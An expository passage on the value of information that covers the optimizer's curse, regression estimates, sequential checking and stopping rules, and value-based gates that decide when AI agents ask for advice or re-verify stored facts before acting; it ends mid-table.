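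The trigger would probably have lost money in the UT markets, where checks cost about ten times what they gained. But a trigger with a very high cutoff would hardly ever check either, so its results would be almost the same as the gate's. The researchers chose the gate's margin γ on validation runs and don't report its value. If checks mostly lost money in those runs, a large enough margin would have prevented nearly all of them, even if the gate could not tell good checks from bad ones.

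The paper describes never checking as intended behaviour when information has little value. That is reasonable, but it makes the gate hard to test, because we can't judge how well it chooses checks if it never chooses any. The study is therefore better evidence for not checking by default, when checks are expensive and estimates of their value are poor, than for this gate's ability to find the useful ones. By contrast, the value gate that Wang and colleagues built for AI agents did buy checks, but spent 33.9% less on them than a fixed policy given the same information. Both had a 0% harm rate on the measure for the gate's own decisions, but the overall harm rate was slightly higher with the value gate (7.03% against 6.82%).

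### Simulated costs and real data deals

The researchers calculated all the costs in these markets from features of the text, not from real sales, and they warn that the figures don't represent legal or contractual costs. Costs in the RP markets can't exceed 1, the highest price the platform can charge, whereas a lawsuit over leaked medical records could cost far more than the price of the data. This cap probably makes checking look less valuable than it would be for a platform that faces rare but very large losses.

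In the demand formulas for the synthetic and UT markets, a simulated buyer becomes less likely to accept as the platform's own cost estimate rises, even if the price stays the same. A check can therefore win or lose a sale without changing the price. This breaks the usual assumption that checking a fact doesn't alter the payoffs, and makes it harder to tell how much of a check's gain came from better pricing.

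Real data deals can be much larger and more complicated than a buyer accepting or refusing a posted price. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists Freepik's sale of about 200 million stock images for roughly $6 million, at 2 to 4 cents each, and a three-year, $200 million agreement for anonymized patient and genetic data from the health company Tempus. A seller in a deal that size could commission a thorough privacy audit for a tiny fraction of the price and use the findings to decide which records to remove as well as what to charge.

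The gate counts only the revenue from the current round, but an audit can also improve later prices, because the simulated platform keeps its cost estimate for each data set from round to round. In the earlier example, an audit worth 0.01 per sale did not justify a fee of 0.02. If the platform expected to sell the same data set ten times, and the data set's cost stayed the same, the audit would be worth about 0.10 in total and the platform should buy it.

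## Why estimates of a check's value go wrong

Someone who uses a value gate has to estimate what a result will be worth before seeing it. The estimate depends on the prior, the reliability of the check and the payoffs, and a mistake in any of these can make a useless check look valuable, or the reverse. In *NH-CROP*, one version of the gate lost money by checking too often, and the paper concludes that learning when cost information is worth acting on "remains difficult".

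### Wrong inputs

The buyer who is 80% sure that a shipment is sound estimates that the 70% inspection is worth 18. The table shows its true value if one of the buyer's figures is wrong. In every row, the buyer accepts shipments that pass and rejects those that fail, because that plan is best by the buyer's own figures.

| Figure | Buyer's estimate | Truth | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
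| All correct | | | 18 | 18 |
| Chance that the shipment is sound | 80% | 90% | 18 | −6 |
| Accuracy of the inspection | 70% | 60% | 18 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the inspection | 70% | 50% | 18 | −10 |
| Loss from a faulty shipment | 300 | 200 | 18 | 4 |
| Loss from a faulty shipment | 300 | 100 | 18 | −10 |

In three of these rows, the inspection leaves the buyer worse off even if it is free. For example, if 90 of 100 shipments are sound, the inspection fails 27 sound ones and 7 faulty ones. By rejecting all 34, the buyer gives up 2,700 to avoid losing 2,100, and would do better to accept every shipment without inspection.

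Good's theorem still holds here, because it concerns expected payoffs calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. A free check never lowers the expected payoff by that calculation, but it can do harm if the probabilities are inaccurate.

Underestimates of a check's value are less dramatic than overestimates but can last longer. A buyer who thinks the inspection is right only 55% of the time will estimate its value at zero and never order one. If it is actually right 70% of the time, the buyer misses a gain of 18 per shipment and never collects the results that would correct the mistake.

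### Trusting a result too much

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares people who react too strongly to a signal with people who react too weakly. In his example, a safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely at first, and the risky action is the better choice only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. A free signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16, or about 0.56. Someone who updates correctly takes the safe action either way and gets 0.

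Now suppose someone overreacts to the encouraging result and raises the probability to 0.625. They take the risky action expecting to gain 1.25, but lose 1.875 on average. The encouraging result comes up eight times in nine, so the free signal leaves them about 1.67 worse off on average.

Someone who underreacts to a signal ends up with a probability between the prior and the correct posterior. They can miss a good opportunity but, on average, never do worse than with no signal, a result that Whitmeyer credits to earlier work. Someone who overreacts, by contrast, can lose any amount if the stakes are high enough. A buyer who has the right prior but isn't sure how far to trust an inspection is therefore safer trusting it too little than too much.

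Underreacting can also make a more detailed signal worse than a rougher one. In Whitmeyer's example, which keeps the same two actions, a rough signal moves the correct probability to either 0 or 3/4, and a detailed one splits the 3/4 result into 5/8 and 7/8. With the rough signal, someone who moves only half as far as they should takes the risky action after 3/4 and earns 5 on average. With the detailed signal, they wrongly play safe after 5/8 and earn about 4.6.

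### The optimizer's curse

An estimate can also be too high because it was selected as the highest of several. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option is more likely to rank first when its error happens to be positive, so the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high.

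In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the average excess is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, it is only 0.07, because the best option then has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

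A value gate is especially exposed to this problem because it picks the highest estimate separately for each possible result of the check. Suppose a chooser knows that two actions are equally good now, and that the check is pure noise, so they will still be equally good whatever it finds. The chooser doesn't realize this and estimates both payoffs again for each result, with independent errors that have a standard deviation σ of 10. The better-looking action then appears better than it is by an average of

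$$\mathbb{E}[\max(e_1, e_2)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 5.6$$

The worthless check therefore seems to be worth about 5.6, so following the gate means buying it at a fee of 5. Averaging over more possible results makes the estimate steadier, but it still settles at 5.6 instead of 0.

The bias shrinks as the gap between the actions' true values grows. With the same errors, it is about 2 if one action is truly better by 10, and less than 0.1 if it is better by 30. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy near the action threshold, which is also where real checks are worth most. The bias grows with the number of actions, reaching about 15 with ten equally good ones. Errors that affect every action equally cause no bias, so it helps to compare actions using the same simulated cases.

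Choosing among checks can introduce the same bias a second time. Suppose a firm considers 100 worthless checks, and its estimates of their value are unbiased with errors of standard deviation 10. About 31 of the estimates will exceed a fee of 5. The firm will buy those 31 checks, expecting them to be worth about 11 each.

### Better simulation and regression

Some of these errors come from the calculation, not from the inputs, and more computing can reduce them. In nested simulation, the direct method, the analyst draws a possible result of the check, draws many states of the world that fit that result, averages each action's payoff over those states, and records the best average. The analyst repeats this for many results. With too few states per result, the averages are noisy, and the best one tends to overstate the action's expected payoff, an error called the optimizer's curse.

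Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* why nested simulation takes so many draws. The number of outer draws needed to steady the final average grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and the number of inner draws needed to keep the bias down grows with its inverse. The total is the product of the two, so it grows with the inverse cube, and halving the error takes eight times as many draws.

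Fang and colleagues tested several methods on a simplified model for choosing between no treatment, antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Learning exactly how well the therapy works was worth about 7 units of money per patient. Nested simulation needed 787 million samples to estimate this to within about 0.5. Replacing some of the random draws with evenly spread points cut the number to 8 million. With 50,000 samples, nested simulation gave an estimate of almost 30. Fang and colleagues attribute about 10 of the excess to bias and the rest to chance. A health service using that estimate might pay several times what a study could be worth.

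Costs like these kept such analyses rare in health economics, according to Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, who propose replacing the inner simulation with regression. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, describe the steps:

1. Draw one large sample of possible states of the world, and calculate every action's payoff in each.
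2. For each draw, simulate the result that the check would give.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each action's payoff from the result.
4. For each draw, take the highest of the predicted payoffs, and average these over the sample.
5. Subtract the average payoff of the action that is best without the check.

For the shipment, the curve consists of the average payoff from accepting simulated shipments that pass and the average payoff from accepting those that fail. With 10,000 simulated shipments, each average uses thousands of draws, so noise has little effect on the maximum and the estimate is close to the correct 18.

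Regression can still give a badly wrong estimate if the curve fits poorly. In the depression model, learning the costs and quality-of-life effects of all the treatment outcomes was worth about 287. Two regression methods estimated this value at 557 and 547, the first with a reported error of less than 1. Jackson and colleagues warn that no regression method is reliable in every case and advise trying more than one.

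None of these methods can correct a wrong prior or a wrong payoff. If a buyer thinks 80% of shipments are sound when 90% are, the methods will make the buyer's estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong.

### Discounting the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend treating a high estimate with "disciplined skepticism", by combining it with what the chooser already knew about options of that kind. Suppose the net values of similar checks average *m* with a standard deviation of τ, and a new estimate $\hat{v}$ has an error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions, the best guess at the true net value is

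$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat{v} - m)$$

For example, if similar checks have an average value of −5, and τ and σ are both 5, the chooser should move an estimate of +3 halfway towards −5. That gives −1, so the check isn't worth doing.

Technology companies have the same problem when they run many experiments and launch only the changes that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta's experiments to estimate how far to discount each result. The discount varies with the features of each experiment, so the method depends less on having the right prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction also depends on whether the aim is to report the winner's value accurately or to pick the right winner. A value gate needs accurate values as well as a good ranking, because the chooser has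 to compare each value with a fee.

To learn how far to discount estimates, the chooser needs to know how valuable past checks were. Looking only at checks that the gate recommended gives a biased sample, since those are the ones with high estimates. It is better to run some checks at random. Even then, the chooser sees the result of the action taken after the check but often has to guess what the result of the other action would have been.

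A more cautious alternative is to check only when a lower bound on the value exceeds the cost:

$$\hat{V} - \beta \ge c$$

Here β is a margin of error around the estimate. If the true value is always within β of the estimate, a chooser who follows this rule never runs a check worth less than *c*. The rule can miss some good checks, but each would have had a net gain of less than 2β, because its estimate was below *c* + β and its true value was therefore below *c* + 2β.

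### Buying advice for a learning agent

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tested a gate with a lower bound. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, had to carry out simple instructions in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds. At each step it could ask a language model for a suggested move, with a penalty for asking.

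Before each possible call, the gate predicts how likely the advisor is to suggest each move or give a reply the program can't read. For each reply, it works out what the learner would do. The learner follows a suggestion only if it passes a safety test and looks at least as good as the learner's own choice, so a suggestion the learner would reject adds nothing to the estimate. The gate then averages the learner's expected rewards over the possible replies, subtracts both the reward expected without a call and β, and compares the result with the price.

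The researchers ran two tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, with two small advisors, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows results with the smaller one, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes each. The results with the larger one were almost the same.

| Rule | GoToObj: reward | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: reward | GoToLocal: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
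| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Value gate, no bound | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Value gate, bound set from data | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| Value gate, bound backed by theory | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

On GoToObj, the gate with a bound set from data scored 0.029 higher than never asking, with a 95% margin of error of 0.016, and made about 98% fewer calls than always asking. On GoToLocal, it made no measurable difference. Always asking clearly hurt performance on both tasks, because the advisor's mediocre moves kept replacing those of an improving learner.

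On both tasks, the uncertainty gate did worse than never asking for advice, though the shortfall is statistically significant only when the tasks are combined (0.010, with a margin of 0.009). The gate may have done worse partly because it often asked when the advice was unusable. On GoToObj, only 8% of the replies it requested passed the safety test, compared with 78% for the value gate.

#### Did the gate choose the right moments?

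A gate could do well by picking the right moments to ask or just by asking a sensible number of times. To separate these effects, Shihab and colleagues compared the gate with other rules that made the same number of calls to the advisor. On GoToObj, the gate beat randomly placed calls by 0.019 with the smaller advisor but by only 0.003 with the larger one, a difference that could easily be chance. It never clearly beat a schedule that used all its calls at the start, which itself did significantly better than never asking.

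The gain therefore seems to come mostly from getting a little advice early, when the learner has learned least. In a longer run of 500 episodes, the gate's lead over never asking shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The schedule's number of calls was taken from the gate, so the gate did help find a reasonable number. But on GoToObj, a fixed schedule of 25 early calls earned 0.111 with the smaller advisor, achieving well over half of the gate's improvement with a third of its calls.

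The gate also made calls when advice was useless. It still made about 60 on GoToLocal and, in a separate test, about 90 on a task that the learner could already solve. It did make fewer calls when each one carried a penalty. On GoToObj it made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01, and none with a penalty of 0.05.

#### Two bounds that didn't work as intended

The theoretical bound was 2.14, while the learner's average reward was only about 0.1. No call could be worth that much, so the gate never triggered one. The bound was so wide because it allowed for the largest possible error in estimating a call's value from a few simulated replies.

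The bound set from data was about 0.002 to 0.003, roughly a thousandth of the size. Shihab and colleagues obtained it by copying the simulator at random moments, running one copy with advice and one without, and comparing the difference with the gate's estimate. They aimed to cover 90% of errors. The bound covered 97% in one test, but in a later test it covered only 47% of errors in cases where the estimated value was positive, which are the only cases in which the gate might request advice.

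The overall figure looked good because the advisor usually suggested the move the learner would have made anyway. In those cases a call is worth exactly zero and the gate's estimate is also zero, so even a tiny bound covers the error. Calibrating separately for cases with a positive estimate raised their coverage to 85% but did not measurably change rewards. Tests of a gate's estimates should therefore separate out the cases where the check could change the action.

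The gate worked better when the researchers could calculate the true value of each call. In a test modelled on a combination lock, where one secret move advances the learner and any other sends it back to the start, the gate achieved 47% of the possible improvement with 0.12 calls per episode. Always asking took 7.8 calls per episode. This suggests that poor estimates were a large part of the problem in BabyAI, although the lock is also a much simpler task.

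### When a simpler rule does better

If estimates of a check's value are poor enough, ignoring them can lead to better decisions. Suppose someone has many opportunities to check, and the true net values of the checks follow a normal distribution with an average of −5 and a standard deviation of 5, so about one check in six is worth making. The table shows the average gain per opportunity for a decision rule that uses the estimates unadjusted and for one that discounts them by the formula above.

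| Standard deviation of the error | Face value | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | −1.55 | 0.00 |

Never checking gains 0, which is better than the face-value gate does once the errors in the estimates are as large as the real differences in value between checks. Discounting the estimates prevents the face-value gate's losses, but when the errors are very large, the discounted gate almost never checks, so the chooser might as well skip the calculation.

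An uncertainty trigger can also do better than the gate. Suppose uncertainty has a correlation of 0.5 with the true net value in this example, and the chooser has used past results to find the best cutoff. The trigger then gains 0.02 per opportunity, which is more than the face-value gate gains when its errors have a standard deviation of 5. The discounted gate still does better than the trigger at that level of error, but it does worse once the standard deviation exceeds about 8.7, the point at which its estimates also have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values. If both rules are well tuned, the better one is the one whose score correlates more strongly with the true value, even if that score wasn't designed to measure value.

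Uncertainty is most likely to track a check's value when the stakes, the fee and the check's reliability barely change from case to case, as in the earlier estimation example. A factory that inspects identical parts for the same customer could reasonably use an uncertainty cutoff, and would gain little from estimating the value of each inspection.

Simple triggers have estimation problems too. In an earlier experiment by Shihab and colleagues, measured uncertainty was above the cutoff almost everywhere, so the agent with the uncertainty gate asked at nearly every step. It earned 0.071 on GoToObj, compared with 0.188 for never asking. It also made 57.4 calls per episode at every per-call penalty from 0.01 to 0.10, because the rule did not include the penalty. A higher cutoff might have avoided most of the damage, but someone would have had to choose a new one whenever the penalty changed.

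Someone unsure whether to choose checks by uncertainty or by estimated value can run a small random sample of checks, record both measures before each one, and compare how well they predict the checks' actual value. The sample should include cases that neither rule would select, since it may otherwise miss valuable checks that both rules undervalue.

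## Choosing among several checks and deciding when to stop

The examples so far have mostly treated each check as the only one available. Someone who can run several checks, and see each result before choosing the next, can sometimes benefit from a check that looks worthless by itself. One-step estimates leave out this benefit because they are calculated as if no other check could follow.

Suppose a firm can sign a deal that gains 100 if a patent is valid and a permit is granted, and loses 150 otherwise. The two conditions are independent, and each holds with probability 0.5. Signing now has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 150 = −87.5, so the firm should decline the deal.

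A perfect check of the patent alone is worth 0 because, even if the patent is valid, the permit still has only a 50% chance of holding, and signing would have an expected payoff of −25. The same is true of a perfect check of the permit alone. But a firm that checks both can sign in the one case in four where both conditions hold, so the two checks together are worth 25.

The firm needs the second result only if the first is good. At a fee of 10 per check, it would therefore pay 15 on average, for a net value of 10. Ordering both checks at once would cost 20 and leave a net value of only 5. If the firm used a value gate that relies on one-step estimates, it would never buy the first check and would earn nothing.

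An uncertainty trigger can do better here. The entropy of whether the deal would pay off is 0.81 bits at the start, 1 bit after one good result and zero after a bad one, so checking whenever entropy is above 0.8 bits leads to the right checks. But the same rule would lead to the same checks at a fee of 20 per check, when together they would cost 30 on average and still be worth only 25.

If the fees differ, the order matters too. Suppose the patent check costs 20 and the permit check costs 5. Starting with the permit costs 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on average, while starting with the patent costs 22.50. When any bad result would end the deal, the firm should start with the check that has the lowest fee relative to its chance of a bad result.

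### Complements and substitutes

Two checks are complements if each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, require the relationship to hold in every decision problem. Without that requirement, the same pair of checks can be complements or substitutes depending on the decision's payoffs. If the deal instead gained 100 when at least one condition held and lost 300 when neither did, each check alone would be worth 50 and the pair 75, so the second check would add only 25.

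Two runs of the same check can also be complements. As shown earlier, a single 70% inspection is worth nothing to a buyer with a prior of 0.5 if they cannot order another. But if the errors of two inspections are independent, two passes raise the probability of soundness to about 0.84, above the action threshold of 0.75, and the pair is worth 11. At a fee of 5 per inspection, a buyer who orders the second only after a pass pays 7.50 on average, for an expected net gain of 3.50.

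For a buyer who is 80% sure, the two inspections are substitutes. The first is worth 18 and the second adds only 4.2. If the errors are not independent, the second may add nothing for either buyer, since an inspector who overlooks a certain kind of crack will probably overlook it again.

### When a little information is worth nothing

A weak check has the same problem as a check of only one condition, because its result may not move the chooser far enough to matter. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result about this. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out its conditions. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and suppose there are finitely many states and signals. The theorem also assumes that:

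- the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly with θ near zero;
- the chooser has an optimal plan that takes the same action after every signal when θ = 0, and that approaches this action continuously as θ shrinks to zero.

The marginal value of information at θ = 0 is then zero. Roughly, a tiny amount of information barely changes the best action, and a small change to an already optimal action gains almost nothing. The fixed-action identity implies that the information also gains nothing if the action stays fixed.

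In the shipment example, θ could be the amount by which the inspection's accuracy exceeds 50%, the level at which it is pure noise. For a buyer who is 80% sure, an inspection that is right with probability *r* is worth 140*r* − 80 if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. The first seven percentage points of accuracy above 50% therefore add no value, and each point after that adds 1.4.

As a result, buyers may want a lot of information or none. If accuracy costs 1 per percentage point, this buyer loses 6 by choosing a 60% inspection but gains 10 by choosing a perfect one. Once the price passes 1.2 per point, the buyer should switch from a perfect inspection to none. Chade and Schlee list such jumps in demand among the theorem's consequences, along with a tendency for people to specialize in producing information.

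The theorem's second condition fails when two actions are tied. At a prior of 0.75, the buyer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and every point of accuracy is worth 1.5 from the start. In *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, De Lara and Gossner (2019) use the example of a person deciding how much insurance to buy to show how the value of a small signal depends on that person's position. The signal raises or lowers the probability of a loss by a small amount ε, with equal chances.

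| Person's position | Value of the signal |
|---|---|
| Clearly better off without insurance | 0 |
| Indifferent between no insurance and some | Proportional to ε |
| Already buying insurance and able to adjust the amount | Proportional to ε² |

If ε falls by a factor of ten, the signal's value falls by a factor of ten for the undecided person and by a factor of a hundred for the person adjusting their cover.

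The theorem can also fail if a signal is rare but decisive. Suppose an inspection detects a faulty shipment with probability θ and never raises a false alarm. For the buyer who is 80% sure the shipment is good, it is worth 0.2 × θ × 300 = 60θ, so even the smallest amount of inspection has a positive marginal value. A short inspection that occasionally finds proof of a fault can therefore be worthwhile when one that only shifts the odds slightly is not.

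This makes the result depend on how information is measured, as Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) measures it by the expected change in beliefs, such as the fall in entropy. If the chooser gets the most useful information of each amount, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, provided information matters to the decision at all. If the chooser gets the least useful information instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

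Whitmeyer's proof relies on mixing different kinds of information, which suggests a practical way to use a small budget. For the buyer who is 80% sure, inspecting one shipment in ten perfectly is worth 6 per shipment, while raising the accuracy for every shipment from 50% to 55% is worth nothing.

### The stopping problem

To value a check correctly, the chooser has to include the option of buying more checks afterwards. Let *W*(*b*) be the highest expected payoff available to someone with belief *b*, after subtracting any future fees. Then

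$$W(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[u(a)],\;\; \max_q\big(-c_q + \mathbb{E}_s[W(b_{q,s})]\big)\Big\}$$

Here *q* is a check, *c<sub>q</sub>* is its fee, and *b<sub>q,s</sub>* is the belief after it returns signal *s*. The chooser can act now and receive the first payoff, or pay for a check and face the same problem again with a new belief. A one-step estimate replaces *W* on the right-hand side with the payoff of acting immediately after the check.

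With a fee of 10, the firm solves the deal by working backwards. After one good result, the second check has an expected payoff of −10 + 0.5 × 100 = 40, which is better than walking away. Before any result, the first check therefore has an expected payoff of −10 + 0.5 × 40 = 10, which is also better than walking away.

The next table applies the recursion to a buyer with a prior of 0.5 who can repeat the 70% inspection as often as they like for 5 each time.

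| Plan | Value of information | Average fees | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect once | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Inspect again only after a pass | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Stop when fails lead by one or passes lead by three | 22.6 | 13.6 | 9.0 |

The last plan is optimal. The buyer rejects the shipment as soon as fails outnumber passes by one, accepts it as soon as passes outnumber fails by three, and otherwise keeps inspecting. This takes 2.7 inspections on average.

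Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the average number of checks under an optimal plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the fee per check. For this buyer, the limit is an average of 50/5 = 10 inspections. About one shipment in 64 needs more than ten, so the buyer spends more on inspecting it than perfect information was worth at the start. Continuing is still right, because the earlier fees cannot be recovered and the next inspection is still worth its fee.

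The recursion is easy to write down but often takes a lot of computation to solve. With ten different checks, each with two possible results and usable once, solving it may mean considering 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, because each check can be positive, negative or not yet done. With 20 checks, there are about 3.5 billion.

One-step estimates avoid this work. Hay and colleagues show that a one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, assuming that the probabilities and payoffs are correct, because whenever it would run another check, the optimal plan also continues checking. If the one-step rule would stop now and after every possible series of further results, stopping now is optimal.

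It can still pick the wrong first check, and no fixed ranking of checks solves this. In another example from the paper, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Revealing either unknown value costs 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the chooser should check the first option first, because the second would still be the best choice even if it turned out to be worth 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, the chooser should check the second option first, because they would abandon it if it turned out to be worth 0.25.

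### Thinking as a check

Further thought before a decision also takes time and effort, and it can change the choice even without new evidence from outside. A chess player who works through another line of play does not know in advance what they will conclude, so the conclusion acts like the signal from a check. Hay and colleagues trace this use of Howard's theory to a 1968 paper by J. E. Matheson and note that I. J. Good independently proposed it for computer chess that year.

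The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of how a program should choose its own computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) reports that in 1991 they defined a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision if the program performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. The program should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value.

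This definition includes the whole future of the recursion, so programs must approximate it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald valued each step of a game search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. One-step estimates can be good enough when single steps often change the choice. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), a conference version of the earlier paper, learns an estimate between the one-step value and the value of perfect information. For the deal, these limits are 0 and 25 before fees.

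Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of computations but only about one action at a time. In simulations with 25 actions, it did significantly better than all the other methods they tried, including the one-step rule. The one-step rule stopped early because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

The blinkered rule would work for the deal because both checks concern the same action, signing. It can fail when the checks concern different actions. Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. The first is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14 to them, and the second is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9. The first is better on average, and learning the value of only one job would not change the choice. But if they investigate both and find that the first is worth 6 and the second 9, they will switch and gain 3. There is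 a one-in-four chance of this, so investigating both is worth 0.75, which the blinkered rule leaves out.

Choosing which computation to do next also takes computation. If a program takes longer to choose a simulation than to run it, the time spent choosing is probably wasted. Hay and colleagues recommend their more exact methods mainly when each computation takes a lot of resources or the decision is critical.

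### Results that later decisions reuse

A check can also be worth more than its effect on the current decision. The earlier pricing example showed this for an audit that a platform could use in many sales. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, gives a formula for an agent that is unsure whether its simplified picture of a situation omits something important. If the two answers are equally likely at first, a single perfect check is worth

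$$c^* = \frac{Tr}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where *T* is the number of later periods that use the answer and *r* is the loss per period from getting it wrong. TV, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well free evidence already separates the two possibilities. If *r* = 2 and TV = 0.4, the check is worth 6 over ten periods and 60 over a hundred.

The formula assumes the answer stays the same, so it overstates the value of checking something that changes often, such as a stock price. Repetition also does not help if the check is worthless each time, as the 70% inspection is for a buyer with a prior of 0.5. The inspection's result could still help with a different decision. If a faulty shipment cost the next buyer only 100, the same result would be worth 20 to them.

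Hay and colleagues also applied their ideas to Go. Go programs of the time chose moves by simulating many random games, and a simulation run for one move could also help with later ones. The researchers modified Pachi, a leading program, to choose the first move of each simulation by the estimated value of simulating it. When this value fell below a threshold, the program stopped early and saved its remaining simulations for later turns.

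At 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of games on a small board against Pachi's usual search method. This was the best of several settings, and the program also chose its simulations differently, so stopping early may account for only part of the advantage. The usual method avoids simulating moves that look bad, as if they were real moves, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

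### Re-checking an agent's memory

Wang and colleagues built a bounded version of the stopping recursion for AI agents that act on stored facts. Their system, AMV-Guard, runs on each action that would change something, such as sending a message. A language model and fixed rules list the facts the action depends on, such as the recipient's phone number and whether the phone has a signal. A statistical model then uses features such as each stored fact's age and source to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

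The system works with losses, so lower numbers are better. Let *R*(*b*) be the expected loss from going ahead with belief *b*, *H*(*b*) the probability of a harmful loss, and κ the loss from declining. The loss from stopping now is

$$V_{\text{stop}}(b) = \begin{cases} R(b) & \text{if } R(b) \le \min(\delta,\kappa) \text{ and } H(b) \le \epsilon \\ \kappa & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiment, κ was 1, δ was 0.5 and ε was 5%. The agent therefore had to decline if the chance of harm was above 5%, even if going ahead had a lower expected loss. The one-step score for a check *q* with cost *C*(*q*) is

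$$\text{VOI}_1(q) = V_{\text{stop}}(b) - \big[\lambda C(q) + \mathbb{E}_s V_{\text{stop}}(b_{q,s})\big]$$

where λ, set to 0.1, converts checking costs into losses. The procedure is:

1. Run the check with the highest one-step score, if any score is positive.
2. If none is, score each check again on the assumption that one more could follow it, and run the best one if its two-step score is positive.
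3. After each result, update the beliefs and return to the first step.
4. If no check has a positive score, go ahead if the limits allow it and decline otherwise.

If a result makes a required fact at least 95% likely to be false, the agent has to revise its plan.

The 5% limit makes complementary checks common. Suppose an action gains 1 if two facts are both correct and loses 1 otherwise. Each fact is 20% likely to be wrong, and a perfect check of either reduces the payoff by 0.1. Confirming one fact still leaves a 20% chance of harm, so the agent would decline anyway and the one-step score is −0.1. The two-step score is 0.46, because the agent can act if both facts prove correct and can skip the second check if the first fact is wrong. With three such facts, even the two-step score would be negative, and the agent would decline without checking.

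The limit on the chance of harm can also give a negative score to a check that takes no time or resources. An agent may go ahead at a 4% chance of harm, but if a check would change this to either 0% or 8%, the agent would have to decline half the time. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that every action remains available after the check.

#### Results in ToolSandbox

ToolSandbox simulates tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The researchers let an agent store facts, secretly changed some of them, and then had the agent act from memory. The table shows averages over three runs of 640 test cases. Coverage is the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead, including after a change of plan. The static rule used the same information as AMV-Guard but did not update its choice of checks as results came in.

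| Rule | Checking cost | Harmful actions passed | Coverage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% |
| Check everything | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Static rule | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% |

AMV-Guard's saving over the static rule comes from responding to each result, like the firm that skips the second check after a bad result on the first. Both rules also limit risk, which is probably a large part of why neither passed any harmful actions, since the rule that checked everything had no such limits and still passed many.

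On development data, turning off the two-step scores cut coverage from 31.25% to 5.31%, and the agent went ahead with only 17% of the safe actions instead of all of them. It usually declined without making any checks.

AMV-Guard also reduced checking costs with two other language models, but its other results did not always improve. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cut checking costs by 59% compared with the static rule, but coverage fell from 45.31% to 39.63% and task completion from 74.79% to 70.16%.

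AMV-Guard's results in the main experiment were identical to those of an exact solution to the recursion, so looking two steps ahead was enough for these tasks. Both used the same estimated probabilities, so the match does not show that the estimates were right. In a harder set of 2,000 cases, an exact solution used more than one check in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for a version that used only one-step scores, yet it spent 36% less. The one-step version probably overlooked cheap checks that were useful only in combination.

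Another experiment compared AMV-Guard with a rule based only on uncertainty. It kept the action and stored facts the same and varied only the loss from a mistake.

| Loss from a mistake | AMV-Guard: cases checked | AMV-Guard: harmful actions | Uncertainty rule: cases checked | Uncertainty rule: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 15.8% | 64.2% | 100% | 28.2% |
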